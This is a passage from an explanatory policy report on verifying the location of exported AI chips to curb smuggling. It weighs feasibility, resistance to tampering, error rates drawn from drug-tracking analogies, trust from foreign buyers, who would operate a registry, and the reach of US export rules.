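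Foster co-sponsors the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but other reports are consistent with it. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia has said that location-verification software is "technically feasible to develop", and prototypes already work on H100s. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to locate its own AI chips.

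Doubts about feasibility therefore seem a poor reason to reject location checks. It is less clear how well the checks resist cheating. Alphabet tracks chips in its own buildings, where the staff want the system to work, but a smuggler might block the signals, tamper with the software or claim that the chips are in storage.

The trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a global system without deploying it. Experience with drug tracking supports the Action Fund's view, because missing connections hampered the American pilots and Europe discovered its 6% alert rate only when it switched the system on.

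The same record is also a reason for caution about what an early alert should trigger. A 6% error rate is bearable when each error leads to a phone call. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If 6% of those checks wrongly failed, lawful owners would be unable to use 240,000 of the 4 million chips exported in a year. The proposal's great attraction is that it would reverse the incentive in the comparison table. A buyer whose chip won't work without a valid licence wants the check to succeed, much as a pharmacist does.

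### Whether foreign buyers would trust the chips

A bank in Brazil may not want American officials to know where its computers are, and may worry that whoever can locate a chip can also switch it off or break in. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and requires the Commerce Department to ensure that the tracking mechanisms do not create exploitable weaknesses. A ping also reveals much less than buyers may fear, since it shows roughly where a chip is and nothing about the model running on it, though thousands of pings from one site would show how large the site is.

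Legal promises may not be enough to reassure buyers, particularly if Congress is already discussing a licence to operate. A chip registry with privacy rules as strict as those of the European medicines system would reassure them more, but it could prevent an investigator in Singapore from seeing what one in Malaysia knows.

Tobacco tracking also raises the question of who should run the system. Critics of Codentify objected that cigarette companies had designed it, and a chip registry that depends on Nvidia's software would be open to the same objection. Foreign buyers might be uneasy if an American agency ran the registry instead. An independent operator would suit them better, but the parties involved would have to agree on one.

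### American rules for other countries' sales

Convergence Analysis found that the United States had no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between them. The United States could require such reports by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Firms that refused to report could lose access to future chips. The group expected substantial protests from allies about American overreach and surveillance.

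The threat is stronger than anything available to tobacco regulators, because a cloud company that loses access to Nvidia's chips may have no good substitute. The government has already moved in this direction with its November rule, which requires licences for advanced chips that go to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Licensing gives the government a chance to demand a record, but Ansari points out that export controls do not themselves provide a way to verify what happens after the sale.

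Without such power, the EU cannot track exported cigarettes beyond its border and depends on a treaty whose members rarely report helping each other. A chip tracker that depended on China to answer queries about smuggled chips would do no better. The tracker can avoid this dependence if the last lawful buyer remains responsible for accounting for the chips, whether or not anyone in China replies. That buyer will often be in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, so American inspectors would still need its government's permission to inspect on site.
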